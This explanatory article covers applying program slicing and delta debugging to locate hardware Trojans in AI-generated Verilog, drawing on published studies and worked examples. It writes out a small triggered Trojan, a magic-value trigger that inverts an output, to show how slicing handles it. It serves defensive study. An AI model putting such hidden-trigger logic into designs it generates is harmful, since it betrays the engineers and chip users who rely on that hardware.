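# Program slicing and delta debugging for finding hidden malicious logic in AI-generated Verilog

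## A hidden trigger in a long Verilog file

Program slicing and delta debugging are techniques for tracing a failure back to the few lines of source code that cause it. Slicing discards every statement that cannot affect a chosen value. Delta debugging removes pieces of a failing input, or of a set of changes, and reruns the test after each removal to see whether the failure remains. Both come from software engineering, but researchers have since applied them to digital hardware, which engineers also write as text in languages such as Verilog.

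A hardware Trojan is logic that someone plants in a hardware design to do harm. It usually stays dormant until a rare condition occurs, and it can be very small, perhaps a dozen lines among several thousand that work correctly. AI systems now produce whole designs, so a person may not have written the file. Can slicing and delta debugging, which were invented to find accidental bugs, also find these lines?

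One obstacle to finding a hidden trigger is the size of the code. In *TrojanWhisper*, Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues (2024) call the search for malicious changes in thousands of lines of commercial hardware code "formidable" and judge manual inspection inadequate for large designs. Once software has translated the code into a circuit, the malicious logic makes up a far smaller share of the design. One test design in *ADVERSARIAL* (2026), a study of Trojan detection in very large circuits, had 171 planted elements among 9.87 million, or about one in 58,000.

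The other obstacle is that debugging normally starts from a failure. Delta debugging needs a failing run to shrink, and slicing needs a signal to start from, usually the output with the wrong value. A dormant Trojan produces neither a failing run nor a wrong output. Even with a failure, slicing may not be enough. *Wit-HW* (2025), a paper on locating hardware bugs, says slicing reduces the code an engineer has to read but is weak at finding the root cause in a complex system.

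### Registers, wires and the clock

A Verilog design consists of modules, which are named blocks of hardware with inputs, outputs and internal logic. Most designers write at the register-transfer level (RTL), describing registers, which store values, and the logic that computes their next values at each clock cycle. The clock is a signal that switches regularly between 0 and 1. Registers change only at a clock edge, usually when the signal rises. Synthesis software turns the RTL into a gate-level netlist, a list of elementary logic gates and their connections. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single RTL statement can expand into thousands of gates.

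Combinational logic has no storage, so its outputs depend only on its present inputs. Sequential logic has registers, so its outputs also depend on earlier inputs. In Verilog, an `assign` statement describes combinational logic, and an `always @(posedge clk)` block describes registers that update on the rising edge of the clock.

Verilog looks like a programming language, but its blocks run at the same time. *Module 011*, a unit of a University of the Philippines Verilog course, gives an example with two registers in one clocked block, where one line reads `a <= b` and the next reads `b <= a`. The registers swap values because each reads the other's old value before either changes. In a program with ordinary assignments, both variables would end up with the old value of `b`. Reversing the two lines gives the same circuit. An engineer therefore cannot step through a Verilog file from top to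 bottom and stop at the first wrong line, since statements hundreds of lines apart may take effect at the same instant.

Registers can delay the visible effects of a fault. In *Pecker*, Tang, Mu and colleagues (2026) explain that a faulty statement in a combinational circuit corrupts the output in the same cycle. In a sequential circuit, the statement may write a wrong value into a register, and that value may reach an output only cycles later, when the statement is no longer active. Every calculation that reads the corrupted register also goes wrong, so failures can continue long after the faulty statement has stopped acting.

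### Trigger, payload and effect

A Trojan typically has a trigger, which tests for a condition, and a payload, which does the harm once the condition holds. Trust-Hub's *Trojan Taxonomy*, which accompanies a public collection of benchmark Trojans, also lists Trojans that are always on and need no trigger. It divides triggers into internal ones, such as a timer or a temperature, and external ones, such as a particular input from the user.

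The same taxonomy distinguishes four effects: a Trojan can change a circuit's function, leak information, deny service or degrade performance. Faruque and colleagues give textbook examples of the first three. The first changes the function of a serial-port receiver by inverting all the data that follows one particular byte, until the next reset. The second leaks data from a memory by returning the contents of other addresses after repeated reads of one address. The third denies service in an encryption core, where a counter advances when the text and the key show a certain pattern. When the counter reaches its limit, the payload blocks the first step of the encryption.

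*Detecting Hardware Trojans* (Malik, 2015) gives a possible example of degraded performance, an encryption circuit that drains its battery after it receives one predefined plaintext. A flat battery also denies service, so the two classes overlap.

The class of malicious logic affects where an engineer can start debugging. A changed function or a blocked service usually produces a wrong or missing output, which the engineer can trace back through the code. But a side-channel leak or a drained battery can leave every tested output correct.

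### One module in three versions

The module below keeps a running total of the 32-bit words that arrive at its input. This is version A, which is correct.

```
 1  module running_total (
 2    input         clk,
 3    input         reset,
 4    input  [31:0] data,
 5    output [31:0] total,
 6    output        parity
 7  );
 8    reg  [31:0] acc;
 9    wire [31:0] sum;
10
11    assign sum = acc + data;
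12
13    always @(posedge clk)
14      if (reset)
15        acc <= 32'd0;
16      else
17        acc <= sum;
18
19    assign total  = acc;
20    assign parity = ^data;
21  endmodule
```

The notation `[31:0]` makes a signal 32 bits wide. Line 11 is combinational and adds the incoming word to the stored total. Lines 13 to 17 are sequential. At each rising clock edge, the register `acc` becomes zero if `reset` is 1 and otherwise takes the new sum. The reset is necessary because a register has no defined value at power-up, so without it every later sum would also be undefined. Line 19 passes the register to the output `total`. Line 20 takes the exclusive-or of all the bits in the incoming word, so `parity` is 1 when the word contains an odd number of ones. Both outputs depend on the input `data`, but they have no other signal in common.

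Version B has an accidental mistake, a minus sign where the plus sign should be:

```
11    assign sum = acc - data;
```

Version C contains a Trojan of the simplest textbook kind. It fills the blank line 18 and changes line 19:

```
18    wire hit = (data == 32'h12345678);
19    assign total  = hit ? ~acc : acc;
```

Line 18 is the trigger. It sets `hit` to 1 when the input equals one fixed value, written in hexadecimal. Line 19 is the payload. It outputs `acc` with every bit inverted when `hit` is 1, and `acc` unchanged otherwise. The table shows all three versions for four cycles after a reset. The third input word is the trigger value, 305,419,896 in decimal.

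| Cycle | `data` | `total` in A | `total` in B | `total` in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4,294,967,291 | 5 |
| 3 | 305,419,896 | 8 | 4,294,967,288 | 4,294,967,287 |
| 4 | 0 | 305,419,904 | 3,989,547,392 | 305,419,904 |

The mistake in B takes effect in cycle 1, appears at the output in cycle 2 and persists. The large numbers are negative totals, which wrap around in 32 bits. After a reset, B agrees with A only while the true total is 0 or 2³¹, so B will fail almost any test that adds something up. The Trojan in C takes effect and appears at the output in cycle 3. Its effect is gone by cycle 4 because the payload never changes the register.

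Random testing will almost certainly miss it. A random 32-bit word has a 1 in 4,294,967,296 chance of matching the trigger, so a million random words have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of activating the payload. Published Trojans can be far less likely to activate. Faruque and colleagues cite probabilities as low as 6.4 × 10⁻²³.

### Detecting a Trojan and locating it

Detection means deciding whether a design contains a fault or Trojan. Localisation means identifying the lines, statements or blocks responsible. For version C, concluding that the module contains a Trojan is detection, and identifying lines 18 and 19 as the Trojan is localisation.

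A method can be good at detecting a Trojan but poor at locating its code. Faruque and colleagues gave 14 infected designs to general-purpose language models from 2024. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro detected every Trojan in the unaltered code, but only 32% to 46% of the lines they identified as payload were correct, compared with 82% to 98% for the trigger. The test included no clean designs, so it did not measure how often the models would flag a harmless file.

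The opposite pattern appeared in a 2025 contest on finding RTL Trojans in gate-level netlists, organised by the design-software company Cadence. Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026) report in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* that the five best teams did well at marking the Trojan gates in infected netlists, but called only 70% of the clean netlists clean. A correct verdict on whether a netlist contained a Trojan earned two points, and the quality of the localisation added at most one more.

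Both tasks are much easier with an oracle, which is anything that determines whether a run was correct. It can be a person reading the results or an assertion, meaning a rule such as "`acc` is zero after a reset", but often it is a model of the intended behaviour. *Module 111*, from the same Philippine course, describes a "golden model" written in Python that generates test inputs and their expected outputs. A trusted version or model of the same hardware is called a reference design, and version A can serve as one for B and C.

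Oracles often cover only part of a circuit. According to Tang and colleagues, bug-localisation studies commonly assume correct pairs of inputs and outputs, but no trusted record of the values inside the circuit. For finished chips, defenders have traditionally compared power use, delay or temperature with those of a trusted reference, or "golden chip", which Nader Tehrani and colleagues describe as often difficult and expensive to obtain for modern systems.

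An oracle can check only the tests that someone runs, though. With version A as the reference, version C would very likely produce matching totals for a million random words. Engineers therefore also measure coverage, a record of which statements, branches or values the tests have exercised. Statement coverage would count lines 18 and 19 of version C as exercised, because both operate in every cycle. But branch coverage would show that line 19 had never selected `~acc`, and value coverage would show that `hit` had never been 1.

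### Scoring a search

Many localisation tools rank the lines of a design from most to least suspicious. The usual score for a ranking is Top-N, the number or share of bugs for which a faulty statement appears among the first N suspects. If the tool puts line 11 of version B in fourth place, the bug counts towards Top-5 but not Top-3. *FLIMs* (2025), a paper on locating software faults, uses N of 1, 3 and 5 because developers commonly inspect only the first few entries. Top-N is rather lenient for a Trojan, since one planted line among the first N counts as a success even if the rest of the Trojan is far down the list.

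Other tools simply mark a set of lines, and for these the standard measures are precision and recall. Precision is the share of marked lines that really belong to the Trojan. Recall is the share of the Trojan's lines that the tool marked. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a file has 3,000 lines, of which 12 belong to a Trojan, and a tool marks 40 lines, 9 of them correctly. Its precision is 9/40, or 0.225, and its recall is 9/12, or 0.75. F1 is then 2 × 0.225 × 0.75 / 0.975, about 0.35. Accuracy, the share of all lines classified correctly, would be nearly 99%. But a tool that marked nothing would score 99.6%, so accuracy is close to useless when the Trojan is such a small part of the file.

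Low precision with high recall is common. Nader Tehrani and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to classify gates one by one, and on one type of Trojan it reached a recall of 0.96 with a precision of 0.03. It found nearly all the planted gates but wrongly flagged about 32 harmless gates for each one, so its F1 score was 0.057.

Malik makes the opposite trade-off, aiming to flag a small subset of a Trojan's gates with few false alarms. On one benchmark circuit of about 8,100 gates and storage elements, the method flagged 27% of the Trojan and 1% of the clean logic. Catching 27% may well be enough for an engineer who can trace the connections outward from a single planted gate, but 1% of a circuit that size is about 80 false alarms.

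Another way to score a ranking is to measure how much of the design someone must inspect to find the Trojan gates. *ADVERSARIAL* does this for a netlist of 1,017 elements with six Trojan gates. The first of the six ranked 34th, so the ranking would fail a Top-5 test. The top 5% of the list, about 50 elements, contained two of the six, the top 10% contained four, and the top 20% contained all of them. Inspecting that top 20%, about 200 elements, is manageable, but in the design of 9.87 million elements, the top 5% alone would be almost half a million.

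## Program slicing, from software to Verilog, 1979 to 2020

A programmer who sees a wrong value on the screen usually works backwards from it, ignoring any line that could not have affected it. This is quicker than reading the whole program. Mark Weiser turned this habit into an exact procedure, program slicing, with proofs that date from 1979.

In *Program Slicing*, Weiser (1981) also tested whether programmers debug this way. Twenty-one experienced programmers each debugged three programs of 75 to 150 lines, starting from a sample of output that clearly showed the bug. Weiser then showed them fragments of code, with the variable names changed, and asked whether the programs had used them. The programmers remembered the slice relevant to the bug in almost half of the 63 cases, even though its lines were scattered through the program. They did not remember blocks of adjacent lines significantly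 better, and they remembered other scattered lines much less often. Weiser concluded that they had probably been building slices in their heads.

### Weiser's definition

Weiser (1984), in *Program Slicing*, a later paper with the same title, defines a slicing criterion as a pair (i, V), where i is a statement and V is a set of variables. Imagine running the program and noting the values of the variables in V each time execution reaches i, just before i runs. A slice is any executable program that meets two conditions:

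1. Deleting zero or more statements from the original program produces the slice.
2. Whenever the original program halts on some input, the slice also halts on it and gives the same sequence of noted values.

A program usually has many slices for one criterion, and the whole program is always one of them. Smaller slices are more useful, but Weiser proved that no algorithm can always find the smallest. The proof uses a program that reads `x`, takes one of two branches, and then prints `x`. The first branch runs an arbitrary procedure that does not use `x`, then sets `x` to 1. The second sets `x` to 2. The line that sets `x` to 1 belongs in the smallest slice only if the arbitrary procedure finishes. An algorithm that always found the smallest slice could therefore determine whether any given procedure finishes, which no algorithm can do.

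Practical slicers therefore keep every statement that might matter to the chosen criterion. The slice may be larger than necessary, but an engineer studying that criterion can safely ignore whatever it leaves out.

### Following dependences backwards

Weiser's algorithm needs two facts about each statement n: DEF(n), the variables it changes, and REF(n), the variables it reads. It moves backwards from the criterion with a set R of relevant variables, which at first is just V. For a statement n followed by a statement m, the rule is:

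- If n changes no variable in R(m), then R(n) = R(m).
- If n changes a variable in R(m), then n joins the slice and R(n) = (R(m) − DEF(n)) ∪ REF(n).

Once the algorithm finds the assignment that supplied a value, it stops looking for that value and starts looking for the values used to compute it. Where a statement has several possible successors, the algorithm combines their sets.

This rule alone misses branches, as a five-line program of Weiser's shows:

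```
1  READ(X)
2  IF X < 1
3    THEN Z := 1
4    ELSE Z := 2
5  WRITE(Z)
```

Line 2 changes no variable, but it determines which value of `Z` the program prints. Weiser therefore adds every branch that can decide whether a statement in the slice runs. The variables that the branch tests become relevant too, which may bring in more assignments and branches. The algorithm repeats until the slice stops growing. Its worst-case running time grows with n × e × log e, where n is the number of statements and e is the number of possible steps from one statement to the next. Weiser found it much faster in practice.

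Later slicers usually store this information as a graph. *Dynamic Program Slicing* (Agrawal and Horgan, 1990) describes a program dependence graph with one node for each simple statement or condition. A data-dependence edge runs from a statement that uses a variable to a statement that may have supplied its value. A control-dependence edge runs from a statement to the condition that decides whether it executes. To compute a slice, the slicer starts at the assignments that could have supplied the suspect value, follows every edge and keeps every node it reaches. *Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs* (Horwitz, Reps and Binkley) extended the graph so that a slice can cross from one procedure into another.

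### Static and dynamic slices

Weiser's slices are static, meaning they allow for every possible input. Their size depends on the program. Weiser's first slicer reduced a 380-line Fortran program to slices averaging 100 lines. On a 15-line matrix multiplication routine, the average slice was also 15 lines, because almost every statement contributed to the one result. Larger programs can have a milder form of this problem. In a compiler of about 500 executable statements, every non-trivial slice contained the same 115 statements.

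A dynamic slice is usually smaller because it covers only one run. Agrawal and Horgan compare the two on this program, in which `f1`, `g1` and so on stand for arbitrary calculations:

```
 1  read(X)
 2  if X < 0 then
 3    Y := f1(X)
 4    Z := g1(X)
    else
 5    if X = 0 then
 6      Y := f2(X)
 7      Z := g2(X)
      else
 8      Y := f3(X)
 9      Z := g3(X)
10  write(Y)
11  write(Z)
```

Suppose line 10 prints a wrong value of `Y`. Lines 3, 6 and 8 could each have set `Y`, lines 2 and 5 decide which of them runs, and all five use the `X` from line 1. The static slice is therefore lines 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8. But if `X` was −1 in the failing run, only line 3 could have set `Y`, so the dynamic slice is lines 1, 2 and 3. Assuming the input was right, the fault is in either `f1` or the test on line 2.

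Korel and Laski (1988) introduced dynamic slicing in *Dynamic Program Slicing*. Their slicing criterion has three parts: the input, a position in the run and a set of variables. The position matters because a line inside a loop may run many times, with different values each time. They also treat each element of an array separately, which can make a slice very small. In one of their examples, a sorting program of 15 instructions runs on the list (2, 4), which is already in order. The dynamic slice of the second element contains only the instructions that read and print the list.

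The simplest method Agrawal and Horgan consider for computing a dynamic slice is to mark the statements that ran and follow only the edges between them. The slice can then include statements that did not affect the result. In one of their examples, a loop runs once and a statement in it updates `Y`. Nothing reads the new value, but the method still puts the statement in the slice. Marking the edges that the run used solves this case, but it does not distinguish between passes through a loop, where the same statement may take its value from different places. Their exact method gives each execution of a statement its own node, so the graph grows with the length of the run. To limit this growth, they also propose a reduced version whose size depends on the number of different slices that arise.

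### What changes in a circuit

Loops matter even more in hardware. Weiser's algorithm relies on the order in which statements run, but the order of lines in a Verilog file is a poor guide to execution order. For example, line 11 of the running-total module reads `acc`, but the lines that write `acc` come later in the file.

*ChiselTrace* (Brand, Cromjongh and colleagues, 2025), which describes a slicing tool for the hardware language Chisel, explains that the usual solution is to treat the circuit as an endless loop, with each clock cycle as one pass. A register written at the end of one pass supplies the value that other statements read on the next, so line 17 of the module can affect line 11 one cycle later.

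Non-blocking assignments (`<=`) affect which cycle a value comes from. When `a <= b` and `b <= a` swap two registers, the value of `b` in cycle 10 comes from the second line at the end of cycle 9. That line read the old value of `a`, which the first line wrote at the end of cycle 8. A static slice contains both lines, but an engineer who traced the values as if this were software would look for the write to `a` one cycle too late.

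Concurrent blocks also need dependence edges between them. An `assign` statement or an `always` block acts like a small program that reruns when one of its inputs or its clock changes. The assignments under the header `always @(posedge clk)` take effect only at a rising clock edge, so each one has a control dependence on the header.

Verilog modules resemble procedures, with ports in place of arguments. When Weiser's slicer reaches a procedure call, it translates the relevant variables into the procedure's names for them and starts another slice inside the procedure. If the procedure's code is unavailable, the slicer treats the procedure as reading and changing every variable it can access. A hardware slicer can treat a module without source code the same way, though this makes the slice larger.

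Brand and colleagues use an 8-bit register, `x`, to show how a slice extends through time. The register starts at 0. At each clock edge, `x` returns to 0 if it is greater than 4. Otherwise it goes up by 2 if it is greater than 0, and by 1 if it is 0. The static slice of the output contains all eight statements. In a run of two clock cycles, `x` goes from 0 to 1 to 3, so the dynamic slice leaves out the statement that resets it to 0. But the slice keeps the test `x > 4`, which is the same kind of test as a Trojan's trigger, because the test's outcome, false both times, determined what happened to `x`.

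Tracing through time is harder when parts of a design run on different clocks. ChiselTrace assumes one clock for the whole circuit, which limits its use on such designs.

### Slicers for VHDL and Verilog

The first hardware slicers were for VHDL, the other widely used hardware description language. In *Program Slicing on VHDL Descriptions and Its Applications* (1996), Iwaihara, Nomura and colleagues proposed using slicing to help with verification, test generation and design. Ichinose, Iwaihara and Yasuura then gave algorithms for extracting or removing the behaviour of chosen signals in *Program Slicing on VHDL Descriptions and Its Evaluation*.

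Edmund Clarke's group presented its work on slicing hardware description languages in 1999. In the journal version, *Program slicing for VHDL*, Clarke, Fujita and Rajan (2001) note that concurrency complicates slicing "considerably". They addressed this by adding dependences between concurrent VHDL processes, modelled on the dependences between procedures in software. This let them reuse a traditional slicer with a new front end that captures the rules of VHDL simulation. They say the techniques "extend readily" to Verilog.

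The application they stress is model checking, which explores a design's reachable states to see whether a stated property always holds. The number of states can be enormous, and slicing away the code that cannot affect the property leaves fewer to explore.

Li, Guo and Li (2004), in *Automatic Circuit Extractor for HDL Description Using Program Slicing*, applied program slicing to Verilog. An engineer names the signals of interest, and their tool extracts a smaller circuit, which they call a chaining slice. Other software can then formally verify, simulate or generate test patterns for that circuit more efficiently. Li and colleagues report that the method handles many Verilog constructs and does not depend on a particular coding style. They also integrated it with a commercial simulator.

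These static slicers mainly shrink a design for another tool. *Accelerating Transient Fault Injection Campaigns by using Dynamic HDL Slicing* (Bagbaba, Jenihhin and colleagues, 2019) instead uses dynamic slices to speed up fault injection. Makers of safety-critical chips, such as those in cars, simulate random bit flips in registers to see whether the design copes with them. There are too many combinations of register and clock cycle to try them all, so the paper uses slicing to skip flips that cannot reach the chosen output.

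They first compute the static slice of that output. They then simulate the design and record which statements run in each clock cycle. The dynamic slice for a cycle is the overlap:

dynamic slice in cycle t = static slice ∩ statements executed in cycle t

A small VHDL circuit with four outputs, *chopper*, illustrates the method. The static slice of one output, `TAR_F`, leaves out line 40, so there is no need to flip bits in the register `H0` when `TAR_F` is the output of interest. Another register, `FF`, is in the static slice but not in the dynamic slice for the fifth cycle, so flips in `FF` can be skipped for that cycle only.

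On a 16-bit microcontroller, the method reduced the number of injected faults by 1.36% to 9.94% compared with static slicing, depending on the program it was running. The reduction is modest, but the method kept the faults that produced visible errors. In one test, the total fell from 12,032 faults to 10,888, while the number that produced a visible error stayed at 8,036.

A short companion paper, *Efficient Fault Injection based on Dynamic HDL Slicing Technique* (Bagbaba, Jenihhin and colleagues, 2019), shows the risk of slicing too narrowly. Its method cut the injected faults in a communication circuit from 210,080 to 960 and the computing time from 171.5 to 15.2 seconds, but detected faults also fell, from 1,696 to 609. That version sliced only the sequential parts of a design, and Bagbaba and colleagues describe it as less accurate. The microcontroller study also includes the combinational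 logic connected to the registers.

The overlap shows that a statement ran in a given cycle, but not that the output used the value the statement produced in that cycle. For debugging, this is a weakness similar to that of Agrawal and Horgan's simplest method.

### The slices of versions B and C

The running-total module is small enough to slice by hand. The table lists what each working line of version C writes and reads, and what controls it. Version B has the same dependences, except that it has no line 18 and its line 19 reads only `acc`. The `else` on line 16 counts as part of line 14.

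| Line | Writes | Reads | Runs when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | `sum` | `acc`, `data` | an input changes |
| 13 | | `clk` | the clock changes |
| 14 | | `reset` | line 13 sees a rising edge |
| 15 | `acc` | | line 14 finds `reset` is 1 |
| 17 | `acc` | `sum` | line 14 finds `reset` is 0 |
| 18 | `hit` | `data` | an input changes |
| 19 | `total` | `hit`, `acc` | an input changes |
| 20 | `parity` | `data` | an input changes |

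Version B has a minus sign where line 11 should have a plus, and `total` is wrong. The static slice from `total` builds up as follows:

1. Line 19 writes `total`, so it joins the slice. It reads `acc`.
2. Lines 15 and 17 write `acc`, so both join. Line 15 reads only a constant, while line 17 reads `sum`.
3. Line 14 chooses between lines 15 and 17, and line 13 determines when the choice happens, so these lines join as well. They read `reset` and `clk`, which are inputs to the module.
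4. Line 11 writes `sum`, so it joins. It reads `data`, another input, and `acc`, whose sources are already in the slice.
5. Line 20 writes only `parity`, which no line in the slice reads, so it stays out.

The slice has six of the seven working lines: 11, 13, 14, 15, 17 and 19. It contains the mistake on line 11 but eliminates only one line because nearly everything in the module contributes to the total, which is much the same reason as in Weiser's matrix routine.

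In version C, line 19 also reads `hit`, so the static slice now includes line 18. The rest of the derivation is the same. The slice consists of lines 11, 13, 14, 15, 17, 18 and 19, seven of the eight working lines.

The slice had to include both planted lines. If a slicer left out the trigger or the payload, the remaining code would give a different `total` when the trigger value arrived, which Weiser's definition does not allow. This holds for any planted logic that can change the chosen output, however rarely, provided the slicer has found all the dependences. But nothing in the slice distinguishes the planted lines from the legitimate ones. Line 18 and line 11, which does the addition, are both there because they can affect `total`.

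The choice of output also matters. The static slice from `parity` contains only line 20 and none of the planted code, so an engineer who started there would have no reason to look at lines 18 and 19. Likewise, the slice from `total` would miss any fault in line 20.

A dynamic slice might seem more promising, since the payload acts only when the trigger value arrives. Consider again the run in which the words 5, 3 and the trigger value follow a reset. Tracing the wrong output in cycle 3 back gives:

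- In cycle 3, line 19 read `acc`, which was 8, and `hit`, which was 1. Line 18 had computed `hit` from the input in the same cycle.
- At the end of cycle 2, line 17 wrote 8 to `acc` under the control of lines 13 and 14. Line 11 had added 5 and 3.
- At the end of cycle 1, the same lines had added 0 and 5 and stored the result.
- During the reset, line 15 had set `acc` to 0.

The dynamic slice contains the same seven lines as the static slice. If the third word is 7 instead of the trigger value, the output in cycle 3 is 8, which is correct, but the trace passes through the same lines. Line 18 then sets `hit` to 0, and line 19 uses that 0 to select the unaltered total. The trigger is therefore in the slice whether or not it fires, like the false test in Brand and colleagues' example.

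Intersecting the static slice with the lines that ran in cycle 3 does not separate the two runs either:

| Criterion in version C | Lines in the slice |
|---|---|
| `total`, static | 11, 13, 14, 15, 17, 18, 19 |
| `parity`, static | 20 |
| `total` in cycle 3, traced back, with the trigger value | 11, 13, 14, 15, 17, 18, 19 |
| `total` in cycle 3, traced back, without it | 11, 13, 14, 15, 17, 18, 19 |
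| `total` in cycle 3, by intersection, with the trigger value | 11, 13, 14, 17, 18, 19 |
| `total` in cycle 3, by intersection, without it | 11, 13, 14, 17, 18, 19 |

The intersection drops line 15 because no reset happened in cycle 3, although `total` depended on the earlier reset. It keeps lines 11 and 17, although their execution in cycle 3 could affect `total` only from cycle 4 onwards.

The two runs differ inside line 19, which selects `~acc` in one and `acc` in the other. Branch or expression coverage can show this difference, which a slicer that works with whole statements misses. Bagbaba and colleagues note that their method can use either type of coverage as the record of what ran.

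Another clue in the traced slice is that `total` in cycle 3 of version C depends on the word that arrives in that cycle. In version A, it depends only on earlier words, because the register delays everything by a cycle. The slice makes the direct path from `data` in version C easier to see, but an engineer would need to know that the output should show only the stored total to recognise the path as wrong.

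### A signal to start from

All these slices need a starting signal. Korel and Laski expect the criterion to contain variables already found to be incorrect, though they add that a slice of correct variables can help with verification. In Weiser's experiment, the programmers received output that clearly showed the bug. For version C, a failing test with the trigger value would give an engineer both the signal, `total`, and the cycle. Without such a test, the engineer would have no more reason to suspect `total` than `parity`.

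Further failures can help to narrow the search. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations*, point out that some slicing techniques return a set of suspect statements without indicating which is most likely to be at fault. They compare three ways of combining the slices from several failing tests: taking all the statements that appear in any slice, taking only those that appear in every slice, or ranking statements by how many slices they appear in. In version C, none of these methods would single out the planted code in lines 18 and 19. Most failing runs would give the same seven lines. If the trigger value is the first word after a reset, the register still holds the 0 from line 15, so lines 11 and 17 drop out of the slice, but lines 13, 14 and 15 remain alongside the planted lines.

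Slicing from every output in turn, as an engineer with no particular suspicion might, eliminates very little code. Weiser did this in 1984 with 19 student-written compilers, each with 500 to 900 executable statements. On average, about nine statements per compiler appeared in no slice. Most of them belonged to unfinished subroutines or to loops that computed statistics the program never printed. In version C, the slices from `total` and `parity` together cover all eight working lines.

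Slicing from every output can also miss a Trojan. Planted logic that only drains a battery may not affect any output value, and then no slice will include it.

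## Delta debugging, from software changes to Verilog source, 1999 to 2024

In version C, slicing kept the planted lines and nearly all the legitimate ones. Delta debugging separates lines by experiment instead, so it needs an automatic test but no dependence graph.

### One changed line among 178,000

Andreas Zeller developed DDD, a graphical front end for the GNU debugger, GDB. DDD worked with GDB 4.16, but with GDB 4.17 it could no longer pass arguments to the program being debugged. Between the two releases, 178,000 lines had changed. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) presents an algorithm for finding the line responsible for such a failure.

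Ness and Ngo had already automated a simpler search at Cray Research. Their method applied changes in order, one after another, until a test failed. Zeller also wanted to find failures that occur only when several changes are combined, and to handle combinations that do not compile.

Zeller's tool grouped the 178,000 lines into 8,721 edits. Rebuilding GDB took about six minutes per test, so trying each edit on its own would have taken 37 days. Delta debugging took 470 tests and 48 hours, although most of the first 457 tests gave no usable result. Grouping the edits by directory, file and shared identifiers reduced this to 289 tests and 20 hours.

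Both searches ended at the same line. GDB's developers had changed "Set arguments" to "Set argument list" in a help text, and DDD could not parse the resulting reply. The new wording was correct English and caused no problems in GDB itself. Delta debugging finds the edit that turns a passing test into a failing one, and that edit is not always a defect.

### The ddmin algorithm

Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) gave the method its best-known form, ddmin, in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*. They treat a failing run as a passing run plus a set of changes, *c*. A change can be an edit to the code. It can also be one character of an input file, if the program works correctly on an empty file. Testing a subset of *c* has one of three outcomes:

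- **Pass:** the program works.
- **Fail:** the particular failure under investigation occurs.
- **Unresolved:** the test gives no clear answer, for example because the program does not compile.

The algorithm has a starting condition: the empty set must pass and the full set *c* must fail.

Finding the smallest failing subset of *n* changes could require testing all 2ⁿ subsets. Zeller and Hildebrandt settle for a 1-minimal subset, a failing subset from which removing any single change makes the failure disappear. A smaller failing subset may still exist, because removing two changes together might preserve the failure even if removing either one alone does not.

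The algorithm divides the current set into *n* pieces of roughly equal size, starting with *n* = 2, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Test each piece alone. If one fails, discard everything else and start again on that piece with *n* = 2.
2. If no piece fails, test each complement, which is the current set without one of the pieces. If a complement fails, discard the missing piece and continue with *n* − 1 pieces, or two if that is larger.
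3. If no complement fails either, double *n*, up to one piece per change, and return to step 1.
4. If every piece already contains a single change, stop and return the current set.

When a small piece fails, ddmin can discard a lot of material, but a small piece is less likely than a complement to contain everything needed to reproduce the failure. When a complement fails, ddmin discards less. Continuing with *n* − 1 pieces in step 2 keeps the pieces the same size, so ddmin can reuse earlier results and go on removing pieces.

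The result is always 1-minimal, because ddmin stops only after it has tried removing each remaining change separately. Passing and unresolved tests have the same effect on the search, since ddmin discards changes only when the test still fails without them.

### Eight chunks, one or two of them guilty

Zeller and Hildebrandt illustrate the simplest case with eight changes, of which number 7 causes the failure by itself:

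| Test | Changes present | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | pass |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | fail |
| 3 | 5, 6 | pass |
| 4 | 7, 8 | fail |
| 5 | 7 | fail |

This is a binary search, and it takes five tests. In *Automatic Debug Down to the Line of Code*, a paper on hardware debugging, Hansson and Granath consider a harder case, in which the test fails only if changes 6 and 7 are both present. By the rules above, ddmin handles it like this:

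| Test | Changes present | Outcome | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | pass | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | fail | discard 1 to 4 |
| 3 | 5, 6 | pass | |
| 4 | 7, 8 | pass | divide into four pieces |
| 5 to 8 | 5, 6, 7 and 8, each alone | pass | test complements |
| 9 | 6, 7, 8 | fail | discard 5 |
| 10 | 6, 8 | pass | |
| 11 | 6, 7 | fail | discard 8 and stop |

A plain binary search could not continue after test 4, because both halves of the failing set pass. After test 9, ddmin does not need to test changes 7 and 8 together, because it already tested them in test 4. It stops after test 11 because changes 6 and 7 have each passed alone.

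The number of tests also depends on the position of the changes that cause the failure. If they are changes 3 and 6, the first division separates them, and ddmin needs 16 different tests. Zeller's 1999 algorithm finds that pair in seven tests because it searches each half while keeping all the changes in the other half applied. But it guarantees a minimal result only under assumptions that test outcomes often violate.

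### The number of tests

In *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a draft of the 2002 paper, Zeller proves limits on the number of tests. In the best case, a single change causes the failure, and every set containing it fails. The search is then binary and takes at most 2 log₂ *n* tests for *n* changes.

In the worst case, no test fails until every piece contains a single change, which takes up to 4*n* tests. After that, only the last complement fails in each round, so ddmin discards one change at a time. These rounds take 2(*n* − 1) tests, then 2(*n* − 2), and so on down to 2. They add up to *n*² − *n* tests, which brings the total to *n*² + 3*n*. For 1,024 changes, the limit is 20 tests in the best case and 1,051,648 in the worst.

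Zeller's experiments fell between these extremes. An 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser when printed shrank to one line in 57 tests. A 755-character program that crashed the GCC compiler shrank to 188 characters in two tests, but reaching the final 77 took 731 more. Toward the end, almost every deletion left invalid C. Wasted tests are time-consuming for hardware designs, since each one may require compiling and simulating the whole design again.

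### Assumptions about test outcomes

Zeller's 1999 paper defines three properties that make the search easier:

- Outcomes are *consistent* if every subset either passes or fails, so that no test is unresolved.
- They are *monotone* if adding changes to a failing set never makes it pass.
- They are *unambiguous* if, whenever two sets fail, the changes they have in common do not pass. This rules out two separate causes of the same failure.

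ddmin returns a 1-minimal set without any of these properties, but they affect how much the result means. If outcomes are consistent and monotone, no smaller subset of a 1-minimal set can fail. Adding changes back to such a subset would preserve the failure, so removing a single change from the original set would have preserved it as well.

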